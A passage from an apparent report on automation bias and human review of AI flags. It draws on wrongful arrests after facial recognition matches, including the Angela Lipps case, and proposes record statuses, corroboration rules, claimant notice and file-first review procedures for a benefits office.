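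Most of the departments declined to answer the Post's questions. Some denied arresting anyone based on AI alone but supplied no documents to support this, and others argued that an officer can tell whether two photographs show the same person. In Florence, Kentucky, where police had made four arrests without independent corroboration, the local prosecutor said he trusted officers to use common sense.

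### Where the caveat disappears

Sometimes the person who writes the next document leaves out the software altogether. Police in St. Louis had a policy that called face recognition results "nonscientific" and warned officers not to rely on them alone. Their complaint against Christopher Gatlin, whom they accused of beating a security guard, said only that he "has been identified". The Washington Post found similar wording in many police complaints. A prosecutor or judge who reads it can't tell that there was a probe image, and so can't ask how good it was. In Gatlin's case, it was a blurry picture of a man in a hood and surgical mask. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. Prosecutors eventually dropped all charges.

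In other cases the record mentions the software but omits the caveat. Robert Dillon, of Fort Myers, Florida, describes one in his *First Amended Complaint* (2026) against the city of Jacksonville Beach, two officers and the Jacksonville sheriff. In November 2023 a man tried to lure a child out of a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach. A sergeant in the sheriff's office ran a face search and emailed the result to the city's investigating officer, whose notes record "a 93% match on facial features". Under the city's policy such results were "strictly investigative leads", but the "93% match" went into the warrant application, and a judge signed the warrant.

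Dillon's lawyers believe that the email contained no caveat and did not mention how many other faces the search had returned. This is an allegation, but the quoted phrase comes from the officer's notes and the warrant. The number, a similarity score rather than a probability, was copied from the email to the notes to the warrant because it was short and looked precise. When a caveat is in a separate sentence, people can easily leave it out as they copy the interesting part.

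The receiving office might also assume that the sender did the checking. In September 2023 a casino in Reno, Nevada, stopped a customer, Jason Killinger, because its face recognition system had matched him to a man banned for falling asleep on the premises. Killinger was carrying several identity documents, including a driver's licence with his photograph and a different name from the banned man's. The responding police officer phoned his sergeant about the discrepancy, and the sergeant told him to arrest Killinger and use fingerprints to establish his identity. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer suspected that Killinger had conspired with someone at the state's motor vehicle department.

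The officer later testified that his department's custom was to accept matches from reputable businesses as identification. According to Killinger's amended complaint, the officer took full responsibility in a January 2026 deposition and agreed that such an arrest required corroboration, which he did not have. The casino settled with Killinger. In March 2026 a judge allowed Killinger to add the city as a defendant over its training. His claim that officers made thousands of similar arrests remains an allegation.

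The Reno officer was holding good evidence against the match, and he explained it away. This is automation bias, but the sergeant and department custom had made it the normal response.

### The Angela Lipps case

In April and May 2025 a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to take money from banks in Fargo, North Dakota, and neighbouring West Fargo. West Fargo police ran the photograph from a fake card through Clearview AI, a commercial face search service, which returned Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. The West Fargo chief describes the result as a "potential suspect with similar features" in Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). His department passed the result to Fargo police, where a detective compared the banks' surveillance video with Lipps's social media accounts and driver's licence photograph. Fargo police then obtained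 a warrant.

US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was looking after a neighbour's children. By her own account she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail. Part of that detention also involved probation violations from earlier, unrelated conduct, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. She first appeared in court in North Dakota on 31 October on eight felony charges and could not post $100,000 bail.

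Her lawyer found bank records showing she was buying things in Tennessee at the time of the thefts (Gall, 2026, *Innocent grandmother spends more than 5 months in jail for AI error*). On 23 December the police, the prosecutor and a judge agreed to dismiss the charges "without prejudice", which leaves prosecutors free to bring them again. The jail released her the next day, 163 days after her arrest.

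At a press conference in March 2026, Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, conceded part of what went wrong. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that his detectives had "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had searched the surveillance pictures as well as the photograph on the fake card. Even a perfect match to the card would have identified only the person in its photograph, and a thief can put anyone's photograph on a fake card. Zibolski apologised to the community but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open.

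Lipps sued the city and the detective, Lucas Heck, on 15 September 2026, seeking $10 million. The complaint says a West Fargo investigator received the same lead and declined to seek a warrant, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*. Attack of the Fanboy, a gaming site relaying a Fox News report on the complaint, reports the allegations that the investigator declined because nobody had corroborated the match and that Fargo police presented it as a positive identification.

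The defendants answered in November. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* summarises their filing, based on a local television report. The table lists the main allegations alongside what the police and the city have said.

| Point | Lipps's allegation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| West Fargo's decision | Its police declined to act on the match because it was uncorroborated | West Fargo police said in March that they lacked evidence to charge anyone in their own case, and that they shared the lead at Fargo's request |
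| How Fargo described the match | As a positive identification, without disclosing that nobody had verified it | The city and Heck deny this |
| Further investigation | Heck relied on the match and did not check her travel or bank records | They deny that he did no further investigation, and maintain that investigators also used other methods |
| Policy and training | The city is liable for its policies and training | The city acknowledges that it had no written policy and no in-house training on face recognition, but denies inadequate supervision |

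The defendants also claim several kinds of immunity and argue that any fault lies with Lipps or with parties outside the city's control. By 2 December they had asked the judge to dismiss the suit with prejudice, which would bar her from refiling it, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026).

West Fargo's statement only partly supports the first allegation. It concerns the theft in West Fargo, and a department can lack the evidence to charge anyone without having judged this match too weak. But two police forces had the same lead, and only one sought charges. If the lead had come with a line such as "searched: photo on fake ID only; corroboration: none", Fargo's detectives could not have made the mistake their chief described.

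### The Kentucky ruling on Osorio's suit

A court has also ruled on the missing caveat in another arrest. In August 2024 a man tried to cash a fraudulent cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran the man's face through a facial recognition system, which linked it to a police mugshot and to a Facebook profile under another name. Kilmer concluded that the man was Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska.

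Kilmer stated in his sworn complaint that he had found the mugshot "using investigative tools" and that it matched the video, according to *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* on the Argentine legal news site Diario Judicial. Police in Florida arrested Osorio in January 2025, and he spent about two weeks in custody. A grand jury indicted him in March, but prosecutors dropped the case in May after he showed he had been at work in Nebraska. Florence's own policy did not allow a match to establish probable cause (reasonable grounds for an arrest) without further investigation.

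Osorio sued for false arrest and malicious prosecution, and Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing, asked the court to decide the case in his favour on the written pleadings alone. In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (quoted from Reuters in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). He also saw "good reason" to believe that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he reached his conclusion.

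At this stage the judge must treat Osorio's version of events as true, so he has not found that Kilmer did anything wrong. For now, he has also rejected qualified immunity, which shields officials from personal liability unless they violated clearly established law. A ruling by one federal trial judge does not bind other courts.

The ruling could still matter to Lipps, because Fargo's defence is that its investigators did not rely on the match alone. Among other steps, a Fargo detective compared pictures of her with the video. Kilmer claimed to have made a similar comparison, and the judge still allowed a suit over an uncorroborated match to go ahead. However, Fargo may be able to show that its detective did more than that.

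### Recording the state of each flag

Most departments in the Post's count had the right wording in their policies, so better wording alone is unlikely to solve the problem. The benefits office should store the status as a field in the record and make its other software depend on that field. The five states below are a proposal, not an established standard.

| State | Meaning | Who may set it | What recipients may do |
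|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | The tool raised a flag and nobody has tested it | The software | Send it to a reviewer |
| Under review | A reviewer is looking for evidence | The assigned reviewer | Wait |
| Corroborated | Evidence that the model did not use supports the flag | The reviewer, after entering that evidence | Open an inquiry and ask the claimant for her account |
| Finding | An authorised person has reached a conclusion on the evidence | A named official with that authority | Stop payments or ask for money back |
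| Dismissed | The flag does not warrant action | The reviewer, without a second signature | Remove the flag and reverse anything they did because of it |

The software can set only the first state. A flag can't skip the states between candidate and finding, but a reviewer can dismiss it at any point before a finding. If a claimant wins an appeal against a finding, the official who decides the appeal sets the record to "dismissed".

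The payment system should block a suspension unless the person's record is marked "finding". The block applies even if a busy clerk misses a caveat. It can still fail if officials learn to click through the statuses, so the office should record who made each change and when.

"Corroborated" is the state people will most likely misread. Even among the flags the good reviewer confirmed, 41% concerned honest claimants. If the housing department's form has only a yes/no box, its clerk should leave the box at "no" until there is a finding. Replacing the box with the five states would be better still.

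A dismissed flag also has to stay dismissed. If the office runs its model every month, the former tenant's name will still be on the register and the model will flag the woman again. The system should suppress new flags based on the same entry, and reopen the case only if something has changed, such as a third name appearing at the address. Otherwise, a different reviewer may eventually confirm the flag by mistake.

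### A source field that travels with the record

The status shows how far the checking has gone, and a source field shows what there is to check. For the woman's claim, the two together might read:

> Status: candidate. Nobody has tested this flag.
> Raised by: claims model, March run.
> Records used: claim form and address register.
> Result: the form lists one adult and the register lists two.
> Evidence from outside these records: none yet.
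> Sent to: nobody.

Fargo adopted a version of this after the Lipps case. The Fargo Police Department's policy *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (25 March 2026) defines a search result as an investigative lead only and prohibits arrests based solely on it. Officers must document who requested the search and why, which agency ran it, how many leads it produced and what else they used to establish the person's identity. Before a case goes to a prosecutor, the officer must review it with a supervisor to make sure independent evidence supports the match.

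The list does not include the probe image, although Fargo's mistake was about which picture West Fargo had searched. The policy partly covers this elsewhere, since officers should submit all the probe images from an incident and may no longer use searches by other police forces. The policy also does not require officers applying for a warrant to tell the judge about the search. In both Osorio's and Dillon's cases, the alleged omissions were in the papers that led to the warrant.

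Banning searches by other forces removes one handover where a lead could lose its caveat, but such bans are easy to get around. The Post's reporters found that police in Austin and San Francisco repeatedly evaded local bans on face recognition by asking neighbouring agencies to run searches for them, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI* page. A source field would at least record these requests, if officers filled it in honestly.

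People will still summarise and copy flags, so the office can make sure that the shortest phrase anyone is likely to copy is true on its own. "Resembles the man in the footage, not checked" and "two adults on register, cause unknown" meet that standard, but "93% match" doesn't. A computer system can also attach the status to every export and printout, although it can't control what someone says on the phone.

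### Corroboration before adverse action

The office also needs a rule for what counts as corroboration. The police cases show that evidence from outside the model's input can still add almost nothing, because the flag shaped it.

The photo line-up is the clearest example. Police put the suspect's photograph among "fillers", pictures of people known to be innocent, chosen because they look like him. If the suspect came from a face search, the software picked him because he resembles the perpetrator, whereas the fillers were picked only because they resemble him. He is therefore likely to match the witness's memory best, even if he is innocent. Dillon's *First Amended Complaint* makes this argument and reports line-ups in more than half of 15 known wrongful arrests after face searches. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, made the same point to The Washington Post: "Of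 course they're going to pick him."

The victim in Gatlin's line-up had a brain injury and told the officers that he remembered very little. He put Gatlin's photograph on the discard pile and pointed to another man. The detectives did not accept this, and after one of them encouraged him to picture the men in a stocking cap, he chose Gatlin. His statement was the only evidence when police filed their complaint. A judge later ruled the identification inadmissible, and the lead detective agreed under questioning that this was not a reliable way to identify a suspect.

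A second look at the same faces does little to catch a false match. A trained image examiner for the state of Michigan picked Robert Williams out of hundreds of photographs returned by the state's software, and described in detail how his lips, cheeks and facial hair matched the thief's. But she was comparing features that the software had already used to select him, and she was wrong. Detroit later paid Williams $300,000.

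Even a correct match can lead to a wrong accusation. In July 2024 Miami police arrested Jason Vernau over a fraudulent cheque for $36,000. The face match was correct, but Vernau was in the bank's video because he had cashed a legitimate cheque for $1,500 the same day. The bank had sent police the wrong clip. The time stamp on the transaction would have cleared him, unlike further evidence that he was the man in the video.

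The benefits office could therefore adopt this rule:

> Nobody may stop, reduce or reclaim a payment because of a flag until the record contains evidence that the model did not use, that the office did not obtain by showing someone the flag, and that could have shown the claimant was innocent. The record must also contain any evidence that points the other way.

A tenancy agreement meets the rule. A neighbour's answer to "Did you know that she has a man living there?" does not, because the question reveals the flag. The last sentence of the rule covers what Dillon alleges about his warrant. He says the application omitted that police had checked licence plate readers and found no trace of his vehicles in the county, and that a restaurant manager had described the suspect as a regular customer, although Dillon lived more than 300 miles away.

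Detroit and Indiana already have a narrower rule that prohibits arrests based only on a face search followed by a photo line-up, according to Dillon's complaint. ID Tech reports that New Jersey legislators are considering limits on the use of matches in arrest warrants.

The police forces that defend officers' judgement are right that a strict corroboration rule will sometimes protect the guilty, because some correct flags will never get independent evidence. West Fargo charged nobody, and the thief may well have got away. But a phone call about a tenancy is a small burden compared with five months in jail. In most of the wrongful arrests that the Post examined, basic steps such as checking an alibi or comparing tattoos would probably have cleared the person beforehand.

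Emergencies need a different rule, because a hospital can't wait for corroboration before it sends a nurse to a patient who may be deteriorating. It can act on a candidate flag if the action is mild and easy to reverse, but it should keep the flag marked as a candidate while the nurse checks.

### Telling the person affected

The person flagged is often the best source of evidence that confirms or contradicts the flag. Lipps had bank records, and Osorio could show that he had been at work. Dillon told the officer on the phone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose, but he alleges that the officer never documented the call.

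People can answer a flag only if they know about it. The Washington Post found that only seven US states had laws explicitly requiring police to disclose that they had used face recognition, and that the authorities routinely did not tell defendants. A defendant who reads only that he "has been identified" may assume that a witness identified him, and spend his effort challenging testimony that does not exist.

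The benefits office can tell the woman in a few lines:

> A computer program selected your claim for checking. We have not decided that anything is wrong.
> Your form lists one adult at your address, and the address register lists two.
> Can you explain the difference or send us something that shows who lives there?
> Your payments continue while we check.

The usual objection is that a warning gives a real fraudster time to hide evidence. Before writing to the claimant, the office can reduce this risk by collecting records that she can't alter. But it must write before it takes any adverse action, and it should name the discrepancy, because an honest claimant told only of "an irregularity" would have nothing specific to answer.

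### Delivering the dismissal to everyone who received the flag

When a reviewer dismisses a flag, the copies in other people's files don't change by themselves. In October 2025 a reviewer reportedly cancelled an AI gun alert at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, but others still acted on it.

People who received messages about Lipps also failed to act on them. Fargo police maintain that the detective did not know she was in custody in North Dakota until 5 December, five weeks after her first court appearance there, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*. Yet Kramer's *Attorney discusses potential lawsuit after Tennessee grandmother jailed by facial recognition error* reported that an email showed six Fargo detectives had received notice of her arrest in July. The two accounts are compatible, since the detectives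 could have known of an arrest in Tennessee without knowing that she had arrived in North Dakota. Either way, the email did not make any of the six responsible for acting on it.

Suspicion continued even after the charges were dismissed. In *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026), one of Lipps's lawyers said his side had asked for a specific statement that she had no part in the thefts but had not received one. Vernau was still trying to remove the charges from his record months after prosecutors dropped them.

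The benefits office can avoid most of this by sharing only findings instead of every flag, because it then has no notices of dismissal to send. Suppose it instead copies every flag to the housing department and the tax office on the day the tool raises it. The good reviewer then dismisses 4,535 flags, so the office must send 9,070 notices. If only 2% of the notices are lost, 181 copies of dismissed flags stay on file, and about 98% of them concern honest claimants.

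Where other offices do need to know earlier, a dismissal should go automatically to everyone on the "sent to" line in the source field. Each recipient should confirm that they have removed the flag, told anyone they forwarded it to, and reversed any action they took. A named person in the benefits office should follow up with anyone who has not replied within, say, two working days. The claimant should get the same notice in plain words, saying "We checked your claim and found nothing wrong." She can then show it to any official whose records still show the flag.

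## Ordering the review so the reviewer judges independently

The reliability of a record marked "corroborated" depends on the reviewer's judgement, and seeing the flag first can bias that judgement. Once she knows that the register lists a second adult, she may assume that an unfamiliar name on a bank statement is that person's and skim the tenancy agreement. The office can reduce this risk by controlling what she sees first and asking her to commit to a view before she sees the flag.

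### Three orders of work

In the flag-first order, the reviewer reads the flag, checks the file against it and decides. In the file-first order, she reads the file, records a provisional judgement, opens the flag and then decides. In the two-reviewer order, one person follows the file-first order, while a colleague reads and judges the same file without seeing the flag or the first person's decision. The two then settle any disagreement.

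The table estimates the time each order would take for the office's 5,750 flags. It uses the same 20 minutes for a flag-first review as before. The other times are assumptions, which an office should replace with its own measurements: five more minutes to record a provisional judgement and reconsider it, 20 minutes for the colleague's reading, and 15 minutes to settle a disagreement.

| Order | Minutes per flag | Total hours | Seven-hour days |
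|---|---|---|---|
| Flag first | 20 | 1,917 | 274 |
| File first | 25 | 2,396 | 342 |
| Two reviewers for every flag | 45, plus disagreements | 4,571 | 653 |
| File first, with a second reviewer only for flags the first would confirm | 25, plus 20 for each confirmation and disagreements | 2,930 | 419 |

Showing the reviewer the flag first is the quickest order, and it helps prevent the reviewer from overlooking the discrepancy because they go straight to it. It suits urgent cases, files too long to read without a pointer, and tools whose flags are mostly right. It does not prevent the flag from influencing how the reviewer interprets the evidence.

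Reading the file first does protect against that, and it leaves a record of what the reviewer thought before the tool influenced her. It should be the default when a person can read the file in a few minutes and a wrong confirmation would hurt someone, as in the benefits office. There, it would add 479 hours of staff time. The good reviewer described earlier released 3,960 more honest claimants than the compliant one. If the new order achieved a tenth of that improvement, it would take about 1.2 hours of added staff time for each additional claimant released, probably less than an inquiry into her claim would take.

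Having two reviewers also protects against one person's mistakes, but using both for every flag more than doubles the cost. The office can get most of the benefit by sending the second reviewer only the 1,215 flags that a good first reviewer would confirm. If the second reviewer is equally good and makes independent mistakes, she will disagree on about 518 of these, 446 involving honest claimants and 72 involving fraud. The second review is worth paying for before any step that is hard to reverse.

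### What judging first changes

In public bodies, an official usually sees the system's assessment first and then validates or modifies it, without ever stating a judgement of her own (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*). The paper's example is RisCanvi, a tool that Catalonia uses to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk reoffend. The 3.2% also covers low ratings, many of which may be right, so it doesn't show how often officials accept a wrong high rating.

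To test the order itself, Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to judge three fictional defendants from witness statements. A supposed AI assessed the first two correctly and the third wrongly. Half the participants gave their own judgement before seeing the AI's assessment, and half gave it afterwards.

| | Judged before seeing the AI | Judged after seeing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the defendant the AI got wrong | 66% | 37% |
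| Right about both defendants the AI got right | 35% | 63% |

Seeing the AI's output before judging helped when the output was right and hurt when it was wrong. Since most of the benefits office's flags are wrong, this favours having reviewers judge each case before they see the AI's output.

But the benefit mostly disappeared once people saw the AI's assessment. When those who had judged first saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or modify it, only 43% gave the right answer, compared with 34% of those who saw it at the start. The difference was not statistically significant. Few of them adopted the AI's view outright. Across both groups, 25 people endorsed the wrong assessment and 67 chose "medium probability of guilt".

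A second experiment used nine cases with clearer evidence and 260 participants. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI suggested guilt, people who judged first rated the defendants' guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, and people who judged afterwards rated it at 28. The participants were members of the public judging invented cases, so the size of the difference may not carry over to trained staff. The first experiment still suggests that a provisional judgement does little good if the reviewer can drop it without giving a reason.

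### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists have a procedure, linear sequential unmasking, that addresses both the order of review and later changes of mind. An examiner first analyses the trace from the crime scene, such as a fingerprint, and writes down its features. She sees the reference material, such as the suspect's print, only after that. The procedure restricts what she may change once she has seen it, and she documents every change, as *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains.

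According to *Biased and Biasing*, a paper on how bias spreads through the justice system, the evidence should drive the reasoning, rather than the suspect. An examiner who can see the suspect's print can "find" its features in a smudged mark, which is circular reasoning. After wrongly identifying a man named Mayfield, the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach, which works from the evidence to the suspect. The change was at least partly a response to the US Justice Department's inspector general, who found that circular reasoning had played a role in the error.

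An expanded version applies to any file with several kinds of evidence. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives three criteria for choosing what information should come first: how little it can bias, how objective it is and how relevant it is. *Operation makalu air crash* applies them to identifying the dead by their teeth. An examiner should learn the type and material of a person's fillings before any history of gum disease, because the fillings are essential. Asking relatives whether the deceased had a particular tooth extracted is strongly biasing.

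An examiner who absorbs a detective's suspicion, even a well-founded one, no longer gives the court separate evidence. Experts have long objected that context makes their decisions more accurate. But *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes Bill Thompson's model of the forensic process, which showed that when irrelevant context lowers an examiner's threshold for declaring a match, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly. A review cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

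In the benefits office, the reviewer would start with the claim form and the documents the claimant supplied, such as the tenancy agreement and bank statements. She would then read the official records, including the address register, with nothing highlighted. Notes by other officials would come after those because they contain interpretations. She would then record her provisional judgement and open the flag. Anonymous tip-offs can bias her strongly and are not very objective, so she should see them last, and only if the claim still needs them.

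The parallel with fingerprints is imperfect because the register entry is both evidence and what triggered the flag. Showing it as an ordinary record gives the reviewer the chance to notice the second name herself. If the tenancy agreement shows that the claimant moved in after someone else left, the reviewer may resolve the discrepancy before learning that the tool flagged it. If she misses the second name, she will see it when she reads the flag.

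### What the queue gives away

A reviewer who hasn't opened the flag still knows the claim was flagged, because it wouldn't be in her queue otherwise. Reading the file first can hide only the reason for the flag and its score band. The colleague who never sees a flag also knows the claim is under suspicion if everything she reads comes from the fraud queue.

Forensic laboratories can use evidence line-ups, in which the examiner has to pick out the correct reference material from among foils. The office could similarly mix unflagged claims into the queue, but a small number would barely help. Adding 639 would take 213 hours, at 20 minutes each, and nine in ten claims in the queue would still be flagged. Adding 5,750, so that half the queue was unflagged, would roughly halve the share of claims that are fraudulent, to about 7%. But it would take 1,917 hours, and reviewers would have to read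 the bank statements of 5,750 people whom nobody had any reason to check.

Mixing in unflagged claims is more practical for the colleague, who reads only 1,215 flagged claims. An equal number of unflagged ones would add 405 hours of reading. It is simpler to tell the first reviewer that about six in seven claims in the queue are honest. She can then count a claim's presence in the queue once, at its measured weight.

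### Prompts that make people think first

Recording a provisional judgement is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can accept advice. The best-known experiment is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice before seeing the suggestion, click to request it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how participants did on the meals the AI got wrong.

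| | Followed the AI's wrong choice | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Decide first, ask or wait | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

The prompts helped, but people with no AI still did much better on those meals. Over all the meals, the AI helped about equally with or without prompts, raising the share of right ingredients from 42% to 56% or 57%. Deciding first did not work significantly better than waiting or asking, so the experiment doesn't show that a written judgement is better than a pause, though it does give the office something to check.

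In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people use an AI for writing tasks. Before reviewing the AI's draft, some participants answered questions about the assumptions behind its plan, some considered what-if questions about changing a key step, some did both and some did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental load. Combining the two prompts may have been useless or even harmful. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so an office should not choose its prompts by asking staff which they like.

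Prompts can also fail in work closer to a benefits decision. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing interventions did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations, and they failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people assign to language models, notes that forcing functions may sometimes make automation bias worse.

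A reviewer who has written "no action needed" as a provisional judgement may defend it against good evidence. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026) propose a file-first protocol in which accountants record an independent estimate before seeing the AI's output, then document a conclusion. They have not tested whether the protocol improves accountants' judgement, and they warn that an early human error can itself become an anchor. The form should therefore call the reviewer's first judgement provisional, and managers should not count changes of mind as mistakes.

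### Whether the model's reasons help people catch its errors

In some experiments, explanations made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. The experienced tutors described earlier did worse with a wrong AI suggestion than with none, even when the suggestion came with written reasoning. *Who Does What?* also reports that explanations led people to overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers.

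Much of the conflict between results seems to come from differences in how hard the AI's reasons are to check. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when verifying the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. People can catch a mistake when the reason is easy to check, but if checking takes as long as doing the work, they may assume the AI is competent just because it gave a reason.

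For the benefits office, "The address register lists two adults" is a useful reason because the reviewer can check the register in seconds. "Address history contributed 0.31 to the score" doesn't help her, because she can't tell whether 0.31 is right or what the figure would be for an honest claimant. Even a checkable reason directs her attention to one part of the file, so she should see it after making her provisional judgement.

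An office can test whether seeing the AI's reasons helps its own staff. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, recommends comparing how people perform alone, with the AI's prediction, with the prediction and reasons linked to evidence, and with a system that can defer or ask for more information. It suggests measuring how long people take, how serious their errors are, and how often they correct the AI.

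### Wrong scores at the Allegheny hotline

Most of these experiments used volunteers with little at stake, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see how trained staff handled wrong scores in real cases. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied the county's child-welfare hotline, where call workers decide which reports of neglect or maltreatment to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. If it scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, the screen marked the report for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

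Because of the fault, the tool received wrong inputs, often zeros where a family had a history with public services. Most displayed scores were right or close to right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with decisions on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

Hotline workers investigated 66% of the reports marked as mandatory, compared with about 45% of all the reports in the study. When the mandatory label was wrong, they investigated 57%. They were therefore more likely to reject a wrong label, but they still followed it more often than not. Some of those investigations may have been justified anyway, because "wrong" here means only that the tool miscalculated its own score.

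Workers were better at noticing when a score was too low than when it was too high. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Of the reports they investigated, more than half of those with understated scores led the agency to provide services, compared with 15% of the others. For scores that were too high, a clear difference appeared only in the top band, which is less encouraging for the benefits office because a wrong flag there overstates the risk.

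The workers could form a second opinion using information from the call itself and the family's correct history, which they could look up in the county's database. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe that these conditions contributed to the result, but the study could not vary them. The tool displayed no reasons for its output. Reasons might have helped workers spot the false zeros, but they might also have led workers to trust the summary and stop looking at the original records.

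The benefits office should at least give its reviewers the same access. Having reviewers read the file before the flag is pointless if the file is a summary built from the fields the model used, because an error in those fields would affect both the summary and the flag.

### Three months of oversight work

Reviewers also have to be able to follow the order through months of repetitive work. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. The tutors read logs of conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students, and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive, and didn't know whether their feedback changed anything.

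After two months, the researchers made six changes. They added a filter for choosing conversations, a page for sharing interesting ones with other tutors, an inbox with comments on the tutors' feedback, a way to save conversations for later and a way to message students. They also used the tutors' feedback to revise the assistant's instructions. The tutors most valued the control the filter gave them and the sense of community from sharing. They also liked getting comments in the inbox and seeing the assistant change, but wanted both more often. They still had doubts about whether their work mattered.

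The tutors also gave contradictory feedback because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can supply that standard. The benefits office has to write down when a discrepancy justifies an inquiry. It can also tell reviewers, a few weeks later, what happened to the claims they reviewed.

This was a small study of how the work felt to tutors who had used the new interface for only about three weeks. It did not measure whether they caught more errors. Some of the features they liked or asked for would undermine a file-first review. Grouping similar cases, which several tutors wanted, would tell a benefits reviewer the reason for the flag before she opened the file. Sharing a claim with colleagues would also reveal that reason to a second reviewer too early, unless both had already recorded their judgements.

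Several tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers. Faas and colleagues warn that this can make overseers' judgement depend on the system they are supposed to assess. A benefits reviewer who learned what fraud looks like mainly by reading flags would have the same problem.

### A review screen and time allowance

The benefits office could divide its 25 minutes as follows. The times are a starting point for a trial.

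| Step | What the reviewer sees or does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the claim form and the claimant's documents | 8 |
| 2 | Reads the official records, with nothing highlighted | 5 |
| 3 | Chooses "No action needed", "Open an inquiry" or "More evidence needed", and gives a one-line reason | 2 |
| 4 | Opens the flag and the records it used | 3 |
| 5 | Answers one question: "What does this flag take for granted?" | 2 |
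| 6 | Makes the final decision and, if it differs from step 3, names the evidence that changed it | 5 |

The software should hide the flag until the reviewer completes step 3, then lock and timestamp that entry. The queue list must show only a claim number and a deadline, so that it doesn't reveal the flag. In step 6, reviewers should have to give the same kind of explanation whether they change their judgement towards the flag or away from it. The flag itself doesn't count as evidence, but a reviewer could write, "I had missed the second name, and the claimant confirms that her brother moved in." If the reviewer needs to phone the claimant or wait for a document, the clock stops.

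At this pace, a reviewer can finish 16 claims in a seven-hour day. If her manager assigns her 40, she has ten and a half minutes for each and will probably skip the file and go straight to the flag.

### Signs that the order is failing

The clearest sign that a reviewer did not judge independently is a provisional judgement entered after the flag was opened. The software should prevent this, but a reviewer may have seen the flag in an email or another system, so the office should compare access logs across all these systems. Judgements recorded seconds after the reviewer opened the file are also suspect, as are identical reasons given for many claims. If most provisional entries are "More evidence needed", reviewers may be using that choice to avoid committing before they see the flag.

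Comparing the reviewer's judgements at steps 3 and 6 separates their own view from the tool's influence. For this reason, the experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) showed workers AI recommendations on images only after they had made an initial choice. If reviewers keep changing their judgements towards the flag without citing new evidence, they are deferring to it. If they almost never change their minds, they may be defending their first answers or ignoring the flag. Seeded cases can show whether the changes help. If the provisional judgements on those cases are more accurate than the final ones, seeing the flag is making the review worse.

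Too much agreement between the first and second reviewers is a warning sign. Two good reviewers who make independent mistakes would disagree on about 43% of the flags that the first wants to confirm. If they disagree on only 5%, the second has probably learned what the first decided, or both are making the same mistakes.

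## Training people to weigh the output as one input

Institutions often tell reviewers to treat an AI flag as "one input among many". The advice is sound but vague, because reviewers can claim to follow it whether they give the flag nearly all the weight or almost none. Probability theory gives the phrase an exact meaning that a course can teach in an hour or two. Changing how reviewers handle real files is harder, and trials of training have had mixed results.

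### How much a flag should count

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a probability. In odds form it is

odds after new evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more often the evidence appears in true cases than in false ones. The benefits office's flag has a ratio of 16, and the odds of fraud are 800 to 4,950 when the reviewer opens a flagged file.

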